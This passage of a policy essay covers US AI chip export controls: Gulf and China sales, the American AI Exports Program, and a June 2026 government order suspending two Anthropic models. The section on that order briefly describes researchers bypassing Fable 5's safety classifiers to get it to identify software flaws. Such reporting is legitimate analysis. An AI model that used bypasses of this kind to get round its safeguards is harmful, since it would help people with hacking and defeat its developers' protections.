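The two Emirati companies' approval lasts only until 6 April 2027. After that they need a new one unless they have become "U.S. companies", a phrase the rule does not define. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that American export-control experts said they had never seen such a clause. It might mean registering in an American state or selling a majority of the shares, which G42 has explored. The US government cannot take back chips that G42 already has, but it can hold up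 the next generation, and that may be enough to force a decision about who owns the company. If the Emirati government gives up G42 to keep getting chips, it will have traded some of its self-determination for computing power.

### How the United States checks on the chips

The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) promised that the campus would meet "robust US security standards". In practice this means checks on customers' identities, an American export-control officer stationed in the UAE, and reporting by the companies. G42 is also piloting a system called the Common Operating Picture. According to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, the system cryptographically tracks the work done on G42's American chips, so that American partners can see in real time who is using them.

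If the system works, it addresses a weakness in the customer screening that BIS introduced in November 2026, because live monitoring would reveal jobs that the operator had not declared. It would not identify a Chinese company that rents through a convincing front company. The evidence for it so far comes from the embassy and from Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of economic affairs, who praised it to Congress and called it voluntary. An independent test would be stronger evidence than either account.

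### Who the Abu Dhabi campus can serve

The Commerce Department claimed that American cloud companies could use the campus to offer fast service to "nearly half of the global population", meaning the people who live within 3,200 kilometres of it. The ambassador made much the same claim a year later. The figure is doubtful, because that area includes most of India, all of Pakistan and Ethiopia, the Middle East and part of Central Asia, which together have roughly 2.5 billion people, closer to a third of the world's population than half. Lagos, Dhaka and Nairobi are all outside it, though Nairobi is only about 3,400 kilometres from Abu Dhabi.

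Distance matters less than the claim implies. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a request from a Nairobi hospital takes at least 34 milliseconds to reach Abu Dhabi and return, compared with at least 63 for Frankfurt. A model takes several seconds to write a referral letter, so the doctor would not notice the difference. A live voice assistant would benefit slightly more from the shorter distance.

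What the hospital can buy matters more. The Commerce Department reserved the campus's computing power for the largest American cloud companies and for "approved" cloud providers. A Kenyan company without approval could not rent chips there to run its own model, and the hospital would buy a finished service from a company such as Microsoft or OpenAI at that company's price. The announcement included no reserved capacity or discount for poorer countries, though the campus would be large enough to set some capacity aside. By Heim's ratio, the first 200 megawatts would power about 100,000 chips. At the speed assumed earlier, 1,000 of them could write three or four letters a day for every person in Kenya.

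As of late October 2026, nobody in Africa or South Asia could have gained anything from the campus, because it was not yet running. That month, The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) reported that the first 200 megawatts were still expected in 2026 and that everything after the first gigawatt existed only on paper. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial?* reported that the first 200 megawatts were almost finished. The embassy's page promises 500 megawatts in 2026, which looks out of date.

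The measurable gains are in the UAE itself. Microsoft estimates that AI use there rose from 64% of working-age people at the end of 2025 to 73.3% in the second quarter of 2026, though the campus cannot explain that rise. OpenAI's new agreements in Abu Dhabi are with the local government, sovereign investors and energy companies (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, described Stargate UAE as big enough to connect every government agency and business in the country to the best models. Exporting AI services is a later ambition, which G42's chief executive was still presenting as a possible business in October 2026 (EconoTimes, 2026, *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*).

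The war with Iran has made the regional plan riskier. In March 2026 Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. After the strikes, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. Four people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the project would probably become a network of data centres across the country, and that Emirati officials were considering air defences and underground buildings. Each extra site needs its own grid connection, cooling and backup power, and according to The National, splitting up a cluster can slow the training of large models. A hospital in Karachi that relied on data centres in Abu Dhabi would also be at risk, unless its supplier could quickly move the service elsewhere.

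### Selling the H20 and H200 to China

The Trump administration changed its mind several times about which chips companies could sell to China. Nvidia had designed the H20 for Chinese buyers to comply with American export limits. The chip's TPP is about 2,400, or 15% of an H100's, but its fast memory makes it good at running trained models. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Sales stopped, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. In July the administration promised to grant licences. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China. Trump said he had first asked for 20%.

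The legal basis for the payment was weak. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications. Later that August, Nvidia told investors that the government had not yet published a rule for collecting the money.

Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20 and pressed companies not to buy it. Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, had added to the resistance by saying on television that he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. Nvidia reported about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025. A 15% share of that would give the US government at most $7.5 million.

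In December 2025, after a summit with President Xi Jinping, Trump offered China a better chip. The H200 has the same TPP as an H100 and more memory, which makes it over six times as powerful as the H20. BIS put the offer into law in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January 2026 change to case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China?* (2026) lists the main conditions:

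- The sales must not reduce the production capacity available to American customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau must not exceed half the quantity that the seller ships to American customers for use at home.
- Chinese buyers must follow compliance procedures, including screening.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.
- The chips are subject to a 25% tariff when they enter the United States on their way to China.

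The tariff replaced the 15% share and avoids its constitutional problem. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the testing condition requires each chip to pass through the United States before it goes to China. US customs can therefore charge an import duty, which the Constitution allows.

The administration approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. But in July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China (AsiaOne, 2026, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*). His statement covered both the mainland and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The number of licensed buyers was still growing (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*).

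The main obstacle by then was the Chinese government, which wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. In August 2026 it let in the first H200s, for ByteDance and Tencent, under import licences granted case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. They could go to Hong Kong, but Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* pointed out that Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run them. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* relayed Reuters reporting that, by November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each and around 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong.

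Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China of H200s and other chips of that generation for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. If an H200 costs $25,000, that would pay for 96,000 of them, less than a sixth of the stock reported in Hong Kong. Either most of that stock had not been sold or the reported number is too high. The tariff on these sales would have raised no more than about $600 million.

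Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and expected no more sales. She gave no reason. China's import limits alone may explain the decision, but the announcement also came one day after BIS released its new rule and five days after Jensen Huang resigned. *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, attributed the permission to sell partly to Huang's personal relationship with Trump, and a concession that depends on such a relationship can end when either man leaves his post.

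| Sale | What the US government asked for | What it allowed | What arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Matching investment in American data centres; fewer AI ties with China | Up to 35,000 GB300s for G42 in 2025; no licence for listed buyers from July 2026 | A first batch in May 2026, size not announced |
| Saudi Arabia | Investment in the United States; security reporting | Up to 35,000 GB300s for Humain | No official figure |
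| China, H20 | 15% of revenue | Licensed sales from August 2025 | Very little |
| China, H200 | 25% tariff; volume limit; testing | Ten buyers, up to 100,000 chips each | About 10,000 each for several companies; about 600,000 reported waiting in Hong Kong |

### Whether the United States should sell to China

Supporters of the sales argue that revenue from China helps pay for Nvidia's next chips, and that Huawei may win any order Nvidia loses. They also argue that Chinese engineers who write software for Nvidia's chips will find it hard to switch, which would give the United States leverage because it could withhold the chips later. Kessler defended the H200 decision by saying that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

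The Chinese government evidently found the argument about dependence persuasive, because it kept out most of the chips to prevent that dependence, even though its internet companies wanted them. A strategy of making a rival dependent works badly once the rival's government knows about it. The strategy should work better on countries that have no chip industry to protect, but the United States has less reason to want leverage over them.

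Opponents point out that the chip that trains a translation model can also train one for weapons or surveillance, and that an exporter cannot see how it is used after delivery. They also worry about how quickly buyers could train large models. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best chip, but at the rate assumed earlier for H100s, one company's full allowance of 100,000 could perform 10^26 operations, enough to train a very large model, in about 29 days. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong have nearly as much computing power as Epoch AI's median estimate of the total smuggled into China by the end of 2025. If China's government had let them in, the country's total AI computing power might have grown by about 30%.

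I think most readers of these numbers would agree that the opponents have the better case, because the security risk grows with every chip sold and the promised dependence did not appear.

The sales did little for anyone outside the two countries, with one possible exception. Several Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so selling chips to Alibaba might have given people in other countries, such as Kenya, better free models.

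### Serving American buyers first

Some members of Congress also objected to the sales because American companies were themselves waiting for chips. The GAIN AI Act would have made chip makers offer their advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate included it in its annual defence bill in October 2025. Microsoft and Amazon, both large chip buyers, supported it, and Nvidia opposed it. Congress left it out of the final law that December, but a month later BIS made protecting American supply one of its conditions for exporting the H200.

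The effect of such a priority depends on how scarce chips are. Suppose Nvidia can make 100 chips, American buyers want 80 and foreign buyers want 60. If Nvidia shares them out in proportion to demand, foreign buyers get 43. If Americans come first, foreign buyers get 20. If Nvidia can make 140, the priority has no effect. Chip production fell short of demand in 2026, so a general priority for Americans would have hurt foreign buyers, especially small ones. A sovereign fund can pay years in advance for its place in the queue, but a Kenyan cloud company that wants 5,000 chips can't.

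The GAIN AI Act covered only countries of concern, so it would have moved Chinese orders to the back of the queue and might have shortened the wait for a buyer in Kenya. The UAE's promised matching investment has the opposite effect because it pays for more American data centres, and until factories expand, the chips they use leave fewer for other buyers.

### Pax Silica

The State Department has tried to bring this kind of bargaining into a group of countries called Pax Silica. In December 2025 the United States and its first partners signed the group's declaration on the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The declaration is not a treaty and allocates no chips. The UAE signed on 14 January 2026, and its embassy lists Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Australia, Singapore, Israel and the Netherlands as other members. India joined in February.

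Members agree to cooperate on supply chains, reduce their dependence on unreliable suppliers and keep sensitive technology away from countries of concern, which in practice means China. Most members have something the United States needs. The Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips, South Korea makes memory, Australia has minerals, and the UAE has capital and energy. In return, they can expect joint projects, investment and more favorable consideration when they request American technology.

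A better hearing for Pax Silica members does not guarantee them favourable export rules. The UAE got its upgrade six months after signing, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) attributed it to the defence partnership and the war, without mentioning Pax Silica. Singapore signed at the start, but in November 2026 BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) still listed it among the five higher-risk countries. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the same rule now requires factories to get a licence to deliver certain advanced chips designed by Israeli companies, unless BIS has already approved the designer. The State Department runs Pax Silica and the Commerce Department writes the export rules, and neither is bound by a member's standing with the other.

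Poorer countries have a harder time joining Pax Silica because it rewards governments that control a scarce input. A country with no chip factories, critical minerals, cheap power or capital has little to trade for membership. Its users may still buy AI services from companies in member countries, on the same commercial terms as before.

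## The American AI Exports Program

The Gulf deals and Pax Silica favoured governments with money or scarce materials. The American AI Exports Program is open, in principle, to a wider range of buyers. Companies put together packages of American AI products, and US officials promote the packages to governments and businesses abroad. The programme may make it easier for buyers to find American technology and borrow money to buy it, but they still have to pay for it.

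### From the executive order to the first 33 packages

President Trump ordered the programme on 23 July 2025 in Executive Order 14320, "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack". A stack is the set of layers, from chips to finished software, that an AI service needs. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up the programme, and the department launched it on 21 October, according to *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*, a summary by the law firm Baker Botts. The International Trade Administration (ITA) runs the programme. It promotes American exports and, like BIS, is part of the Commerce Department.

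That October ITA asked the public how to run the programme, in a Federal Register request that contained 28 questions and drew 238 comments. ITA asked who should join, which countries should come first and which kinds of federal support would help exporters most. It also invited potential buyers to answer, but none of the questions was about what they could afford. Companies asked for more time, and ITA moved the deadline to 13 December, according to its *Commerce Extends RFI Phase of American AI Exports Program* (2025).

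In March 2026 the Department of Commerce (2026) described two kinds of consortium, or team of companies. A pre-set consortium offers a complete package to any suitable buyer. An on-demand consortium forms for one deal and supplies only the layers needed for it.

Pre-set consortia could apply from 1 April to 30 June, and 78 did, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). ITA had planned to check each application within 14 business days and decide within 60 days after that, so the last decisions would have come in late September. The Commerce Department announced the first 33 consortia on 16 November, after renaming the scheme the American SI Exports Program.

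The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* reports that 19 companies, including the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks, lead the 33 consortia. It also notes that selection is not an export contract. The other 45 applications may have failed or still be under review, and unsuccessful applicants can revise and resubmit their proposals. Applications for on-demand consortia were due to open on 30 November.

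### What a package must contain

The rules are in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). A full-stack package must include products or services in five layers. For the hospital dictation software described earlier, they might look like this:

| Layer | In a hospital dictation system | Who may supply it |
|---|---|---|
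| Hardware and cloud services | Servers, or rented computing power | Companies from most countries, but American content should make up at least 51% of the value |
| Data systems | Tools that clean and label recordings of doctors' speech | No company based in, or controlled from, a country of concern |
| Models | The model that writes the referral letter | An owner that is at least 51% American-owned and controlled, with exceptions |
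| Security | Protection for the model and patient records | Same rule as for data systems |
| Applications | The program the doctor uses, linked to hospital records | Same rule as for data systems |

No consortium member, subcontractor or local partner may come from a country of concern, meaning one named in the 2026 defence act, such as China. Companies from other foreign countries can join, but the company that leads the consortium must be American and have no foreign parent. The biggest supplier in each layer must be a member. Firms in the buyer's country can install the system, maintain it and train staff without becoming members.

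Under the 51% figure, if a package contains $10 million of hardware, $5.1 million of that value should come from manufacturing in the United States, including American parts, assembly and related services. A chip that Nvidia designs in California and TSMC makes in Taiwan may therefore earn less than full credit, even though Nvidia is an American company. A shortfall does not automatically disqualify a consortium, but ITA may ask it to change its suppliers.

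A consortium can use an open-weight model from, say, a French developer if a majority-American company deploys, secures and supports it. ITA will not accept open-weight models from Chinese developers, even if the buyer would run them on its own servers.

In exceptional cases, a foreign company may supply a closed model or the largest share of the hardware, but only in a package for its home country. ITA calls such a company a National Champion Enterprise. An Indian developer could supply a closed model for India this way, but not for Malawi. The exception mostly helps countries that already have an AI industry. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen AI*, which relays the Wall Street Journal, uses a similar phrase differently, reporting that the administration planned to name more than two dozen American companies "national champions".

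A package doesn't have to put any chips in the buyer's country, because ITA counts cloud services as part of the hardware layer. Salesforce, an American business-software company, offers a package that runs on its own cloud architecture and uses both its own models and other companies' models (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). A foreign ministry that bought something similar would get hosted access with added services.

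### How the Commerce Department chooses

The Secretary of Commerce decides whether a package serves the American national interest, after consulting the Departments of State, War and Energy and the White House science office. The Commerce Department considers whether a proposal meets the rules and advances the executive order's aims, and how well it handles national security and cybersecurity. It uses no points system and sets no limit on the number of packages.

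Each consortium must name the countries or regions it wants to sell to and the foreign competitors there. ITA considers the case for American support stronger when it could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern. A government with an offer from Huawei is therefore a more attractive target than one with no offers, though the government with no offers may need the help more.

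The published criteria do not include price or results for the buyer. Consortia may describe plans to train workers or provide electricity and internet connections, but ITA treats these as optional, even for countries where hospitals lack them.

### What selection brings a consortium

US officials put the chosen packages on a "menu" for foreign buyers. When officials think it is in the American interest, ITA may introduce a consortium to foreign officials, support its bid, present it at official events, move its export licence applications up the queue or refer it to public lenders. ITA does not promise a licence, a loan or a sale, and it can support a competing American company outside the programme.

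The value of quicker licence review depends on the destination. Exports of advanced AI chips need a licence for roughly 45 countries. Malawi is not one of them, so a consortium selling there gains nothing from quicker review. A consortium selling chips to an Indonesian-owned data centre does need a licence, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule, so quicker review could save it time. But it could also avoid the licence by having an American company own the data centre, which would get the service running sooner and leave Indonesia with less control over it.

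### What the public lenders can finance

Executive Order 14320 told federal agencies to use their existing financing powers to support the chosen packages, as far as the law allows. A group chaired by the Secretary of State coordinates the work. The laws ITA lists belong to three agencies:

- **The Export-Import Bank (EXIM)** lends to foreign buyers of American goods and services, or guarantees a commercial bank's loan to them. It normally covers up to 85% of a contract and must have a reasonable assurance that the buyer will repay.
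- **The International Development Finance Corporation (DFC)** invests in projects in developing countries. It can lend, guarantee loans, buy shares and insure investors against political risks such as expropriation.
- **The Trade and Development Agency** pays for feasibility studies and technical assistance for projects that could lead to American exports.

These agencies have supported similar projects before. In 2023 EXIM approved a loan of more than $900 million for two solar plants in Angola. DFC committed up to $300 million to Africa Data Centres, which builds and runs data centres on the continent. Both commitments fund equipment and buildings that should last for years. AI services also involve subscriptions and technical support, which the buyer must pay for every year.

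The first packages are too new to have a lending record. On the programme's website, the Department of Commerce offers only to "route and expedite" financing requests. Each lender still applies its own rules, so a package that serves American interests can fail to get financing because the buyer is a poor credit risk.

### How a health ministry might buy a package

Suppose Malawi's health ministry wants dictation software for 4,000 doctors, nurses and clinical officers. Each would write about ten letters or patient notes a day.

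**Finding an offer.** ITA operates in 80 foreign markets, fewer than half the world's countries. In the others, a ministry may depend on an embassy official who handles many other subjects. A ministry in Malawi also needs a consortium that wants to sell there. A company might include Malawi in a package for all of southern Africa without having staff there or software that understands Chichewa, the country's most widely spoken language. According to the Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia* page, US officials arrange deals for "trusted foreign buyers". Neither that page nor the call for proposals defines the phrase, so a ministry can't know in advance whether it qualifies.

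The menu could save the ministry work, because each consortium has already assembled the layers and the US government has checked them. But the ministry still needs to know whether the software makes dangerous mistakes in Chichewa or in English with a Malawian accent. The American review covers ownership and security, and the published criteria don't include tests in a hospital. The ministry would learn more from a trial in five hospitals before signing. If the ministry considers only the menu, it will also miss Chinese offers and any local system that might be cheaper.

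**Getting a loan.** Suppose the contract costs $20 million for laptops, microphones, internet equipment, installation and training. EXIM could lend up to 85%:

$20 million × 0.85 = $17 million

The ministry would have to find the other $3 million itself. Repaying the loan in equal annual payments over seven years at 6% interest would cost about $3 million a year. EXIM might refuse, because Malawi has spent recent years trying to renegotiate its foreign debts. Malawi's finance ministry might also refuse to guarantee the loan. The payments would probably be in dollars, so if the kwacha lost a third of its value, their cost in kwacha would rise by half.

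DFC could instead lend to a private company that owned the equipment and charged the ministry a fee. The loan would stay off the ministry's books, but the fee would add to the ministry's yearly costs.

If the supplier charged $20 a month per user, subscriptions would cost $960,000 a year. Suppose internet connections, repairs and technical support cost another $1.5 million. With the loan payments, the ministry would pay about $5.5 million a year. If the laptops lasted five years, it would have to replace them while still paying for the old ones.

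The ministry could save money by paying for usage instead of subscriptions. Its staff would write 10 million documents a year (4,000 people × 10 a day × 250 working days). At two cents each, including speech recognition, these would cost $200,000, about a fifth of the cost of the subscriptions. The computers, connections and support would still cost far more than the AI model, and the ministry could buy many of them locally.

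The project could therefore fail after a successful launch. A new government might cut the budget, or the supplier might raise its price once the hospitals relied on the software. The US government might also restrict the model, as BIS did with two Claude models in June 2026. Before signing, the ministry would need a budget for running costs beyond the first year, the right to take its data to another supplier and a way to keep working without the software. An aid grant could pay some of the running costs, but selection for the menu doesn't come with a grant.

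### American market share and the buyer's needs

Executive Order 14320 is openly meant to serve American interests. It aims to have "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models" adopted worldwide (quoted in CyberScoop) and to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. William Kimmitt, who heads ITA, expects the programme to support well-paid American jobs and build the world's AI infrastructure on American technology and values, according to the Department of Commerce (2026).

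These aims can fit with the buyer's needs. A ministry with a small technical staff may struggle to combine servers, models and security from five companies, so it could be worth paying more for a consortium that does this work and has one company responsible if something breaks. If Huawei is the only other bidder, an American offer may also help the ministry negotiate. Shared security standards can protect patients too, whatever the American motive for promoting them.

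A package may include things the buyer doesn't need. ITA requires pre-set consortia to be able to supply all five layers, but it allows a buyer to take only some of them. The ministry in Malawi could take the software and buy laptops locally, if the consortium agreed to sell the software separately. The on-demand route should suit such a buyer better, because a consortium can form around what the buyer wants. However, companies have to apply, so a ministry can't use this route if its order is too small to interest them.

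Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, described the programme as a way to share a "trusted, sovereign AI stack with the world". It is unclear what makes the stack sovereign for the buyer, because ITA's rules require a consortium to explain who will build, own and operate the system, but not to give the buyer control of the data centre, the model or the encryption keys. A government that wants such control must negotiate for it. An open-weight model on local servers would help, but few ministries have the engineers to run one.

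Supporters can reply that a Chinese package may create just as much dependence. This is a good answer for a ministry whose alternative is a complete system that Huawei would run, but a weaker one for a ministry that could download a model and hire a local company to run it. The second ministry may still prefer an American system for its quality or security, but it would give up some control.

Some American critics object for the opposite reason. Hindustan Times reports calls to put national security ahead of market share, after the reports about Jensen Huang and about Chinese companies getting Nvidia chips through loopholes. The critics worry that officials whose job is to promote exports will press for chip sales that BIS ought to refuse. The defence is that selected packages still need any licence the rules require, and that officials consider each package's end user and security. This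 is convincing for hospital software, which needs little computing power and can run in an American company's data centre. It is less convincing for a package built around a large new data centre abroad, because a quick decision could leave BIS less time to check who will use the chips.

The Commerce Department could make the programme more useful to poorer buyers without giving up its commercial aims. It could ask each consortium to publish the cost of its package over seven years, including subscriptions and replacements, and to test the software in the buyer's main languages. It could also give extra weight to packages that include training for local staff. Companies would have to do more work before applying, and some might lose interest in small markets. But a ministry that knew the full cost before it borrowed would be less likely to abandon the system later, which would also benefit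 the supplier.

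## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and access for allies afterwards

A ministry that buys hosted AI through the exports programme depends on the US government allowing the service to continue. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two of the most capable American models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic, which makes them, switched them off for everyone. The department lifted the order 18 days later. The US government has since kept a say in who can use the strongest models first, and allied governments have had to ask for access.

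### From Project Glasswing to the order

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The company judged it too dangerous for general release and instead gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among these organisations. According to Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update*, the partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first month.

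On 2 June the company announced that about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries, would join the project. On the same day President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which directed federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government their most capable models before release.

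Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that seem to involve help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it.

At 5:21 p.m. in Washington on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get an individual licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring "the Mythos or Fable models" to any country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's reporting and quotes the letter's main sentence. Under the deemed export rule, this included foreign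 staff at Anthropic's American offices. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary from a law firm that later challenged the order in court.

BIS normally uses is-informed letters like this one for chips and chip-making equipment. In 2025, for example, it wrote to Nvidia about sales to China. The letters usually concern particular customers, and BIS doesn't publish them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that they often come before a public rule. It says the use of such a letter isn't new, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

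On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees or to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). In the letter, Lutnick called these organisations "trusted partners", as quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place.

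The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its strongest models, to report serious bypasses quickly and to set aside computing power for government research. These promises look like part of the settlement, although Anthropic did not describe them as a condition of it.

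### Why a rule about foreigners cut off everyone

Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An AI company usually knows a customer's email address, payment details and rough location, none of which establishes nationality. The order covered foreign persons inside the United States, so if Anthropic had blocked every internet address outside the country, it would still have broken the order by serving a French engineer working in Boston. It would also have cut off an American nurse working in Nairobi, who was not a foreign person under the order.

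Many people also use Claude through another company. Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian company, plans to give Claude to 50,000 of its employees in 56 countries. Other businesses build Claude into their own products or use it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, so Anthropic may never learn who typed a request. Anthropic could not sort hundreds of millions of people by nationality in 90 minutes, so it could be sure of complying only by shutting off access for everyone.

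The letter arrived in Washington at 12:21 a.m. on Saturday, Nairobi time. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so if the hospital's dictation software had been using Fable 5 and could switch to an older Claude model, it would have kept working, perhaps with slightly worse dictated letters. If the supplier had built the software around Fable 5 alone, doctors would have gone back to typing until somebody changed it.

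If a similar order comes, Anthropic may be able to separate its users by nationality. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the company has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on citizenship and nationality. Separating users this way would make a future order less disruptive for Americans and could make it worse for everyone else. In June, American businesses also lost access to Fable 5, which gave the government a reason to settle quickly. If only foreigners had lost access, fewer people with influence in Washington would have complained.

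### Three explanations for the order

The Commerce Department did not publicly explain the order, and Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Three explanations have circulated.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws that its classifiers should have kept it from discussing. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave the government's side, saying the bypass was serious enough to give users a working cyber weapon (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). He claimed that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused.

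Froman writes in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that some people believe the government acted because Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecoms company without the White House's permission.

In February the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company tried to limit military use of its models, and the two were still in court when the June order came. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and some observers saw the order as another punishment for Anthropic.

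Anthropic's account of the bypass differs from Sacks's. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow technique that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The flaws were minor and already known. The government had described its evidence to the company only verbally. Anthropic later tested whether eight other models could produce the most worrying result in Amazon's report, a demonstration of how to exploit one flaw. All eight could, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

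The company ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result, but they are specific enough for others to repeat, and the government has published nothing comparable. If a Chinese model can do the same thing, keeping Fable 5 from foreigners would not have kept this ability from Chinese hackers.

Sacks's account still has some merit. A bypass that works on one task may work on others, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find one that unlocks a wide range of hacking skills. The company also fixed the reported problem within about two weeks, using a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also stops a larger number of harmless coding requests. If the government did ask for a fix before 12 June and Anthropic refused, the order was easier to justify. Anthropic did not mention such a request in its statement that day, and the public record doesn't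 establish whether this happened.

The South Korean explanation is less well supported, since Froman names no source. If true, though, it would matter a great deal to allies, because it would mean the administration objected to a foreign company having the model at all, however good the safeguards were.

### Whether using a model from abroad is an export

Lutnick's letter cited two legal powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

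Both powers apply to exports, and hosted access does not fit that category well. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on its website when it wrote to Anthropic. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked power over remote use.

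Rozenshtein, a law professor, looked at other ways to justify the order. The model weights fit export law best, but ordinary users never receive them. A control on weights would therefore mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, who might include the researchers needed to fix the problem.

The government could also argue that some of the model's answers are exports. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so step-by-step help with a hacking tool might qualify. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify blocking every foreign user only if Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, such as a translated letter. The Harvard Law Review treats the status of a model's reply to a foreigner as an open question.

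The order's reach was another weak point. BIS's rule on military intelligence services concerns named countries, but Lutnick applied it to every foreigner, including Canadians and Japanese. Mayer Brown accepted that public reports about the models' capabilities supported the concern about hostile intelligence services, but found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on those grounds.

In a letter sent on 18 June, members of Congress asked the Commerce Department whether it had consulted other agencies and the public before treating the models as an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

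A court might have answered some of these questions. Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company with staff in Canada, sued the government on 23 June in the federal court in Washington, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion had built its product on Fable 5. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion argued it had a contractual right to the model and that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. Legion asked the judge to cancel the order.

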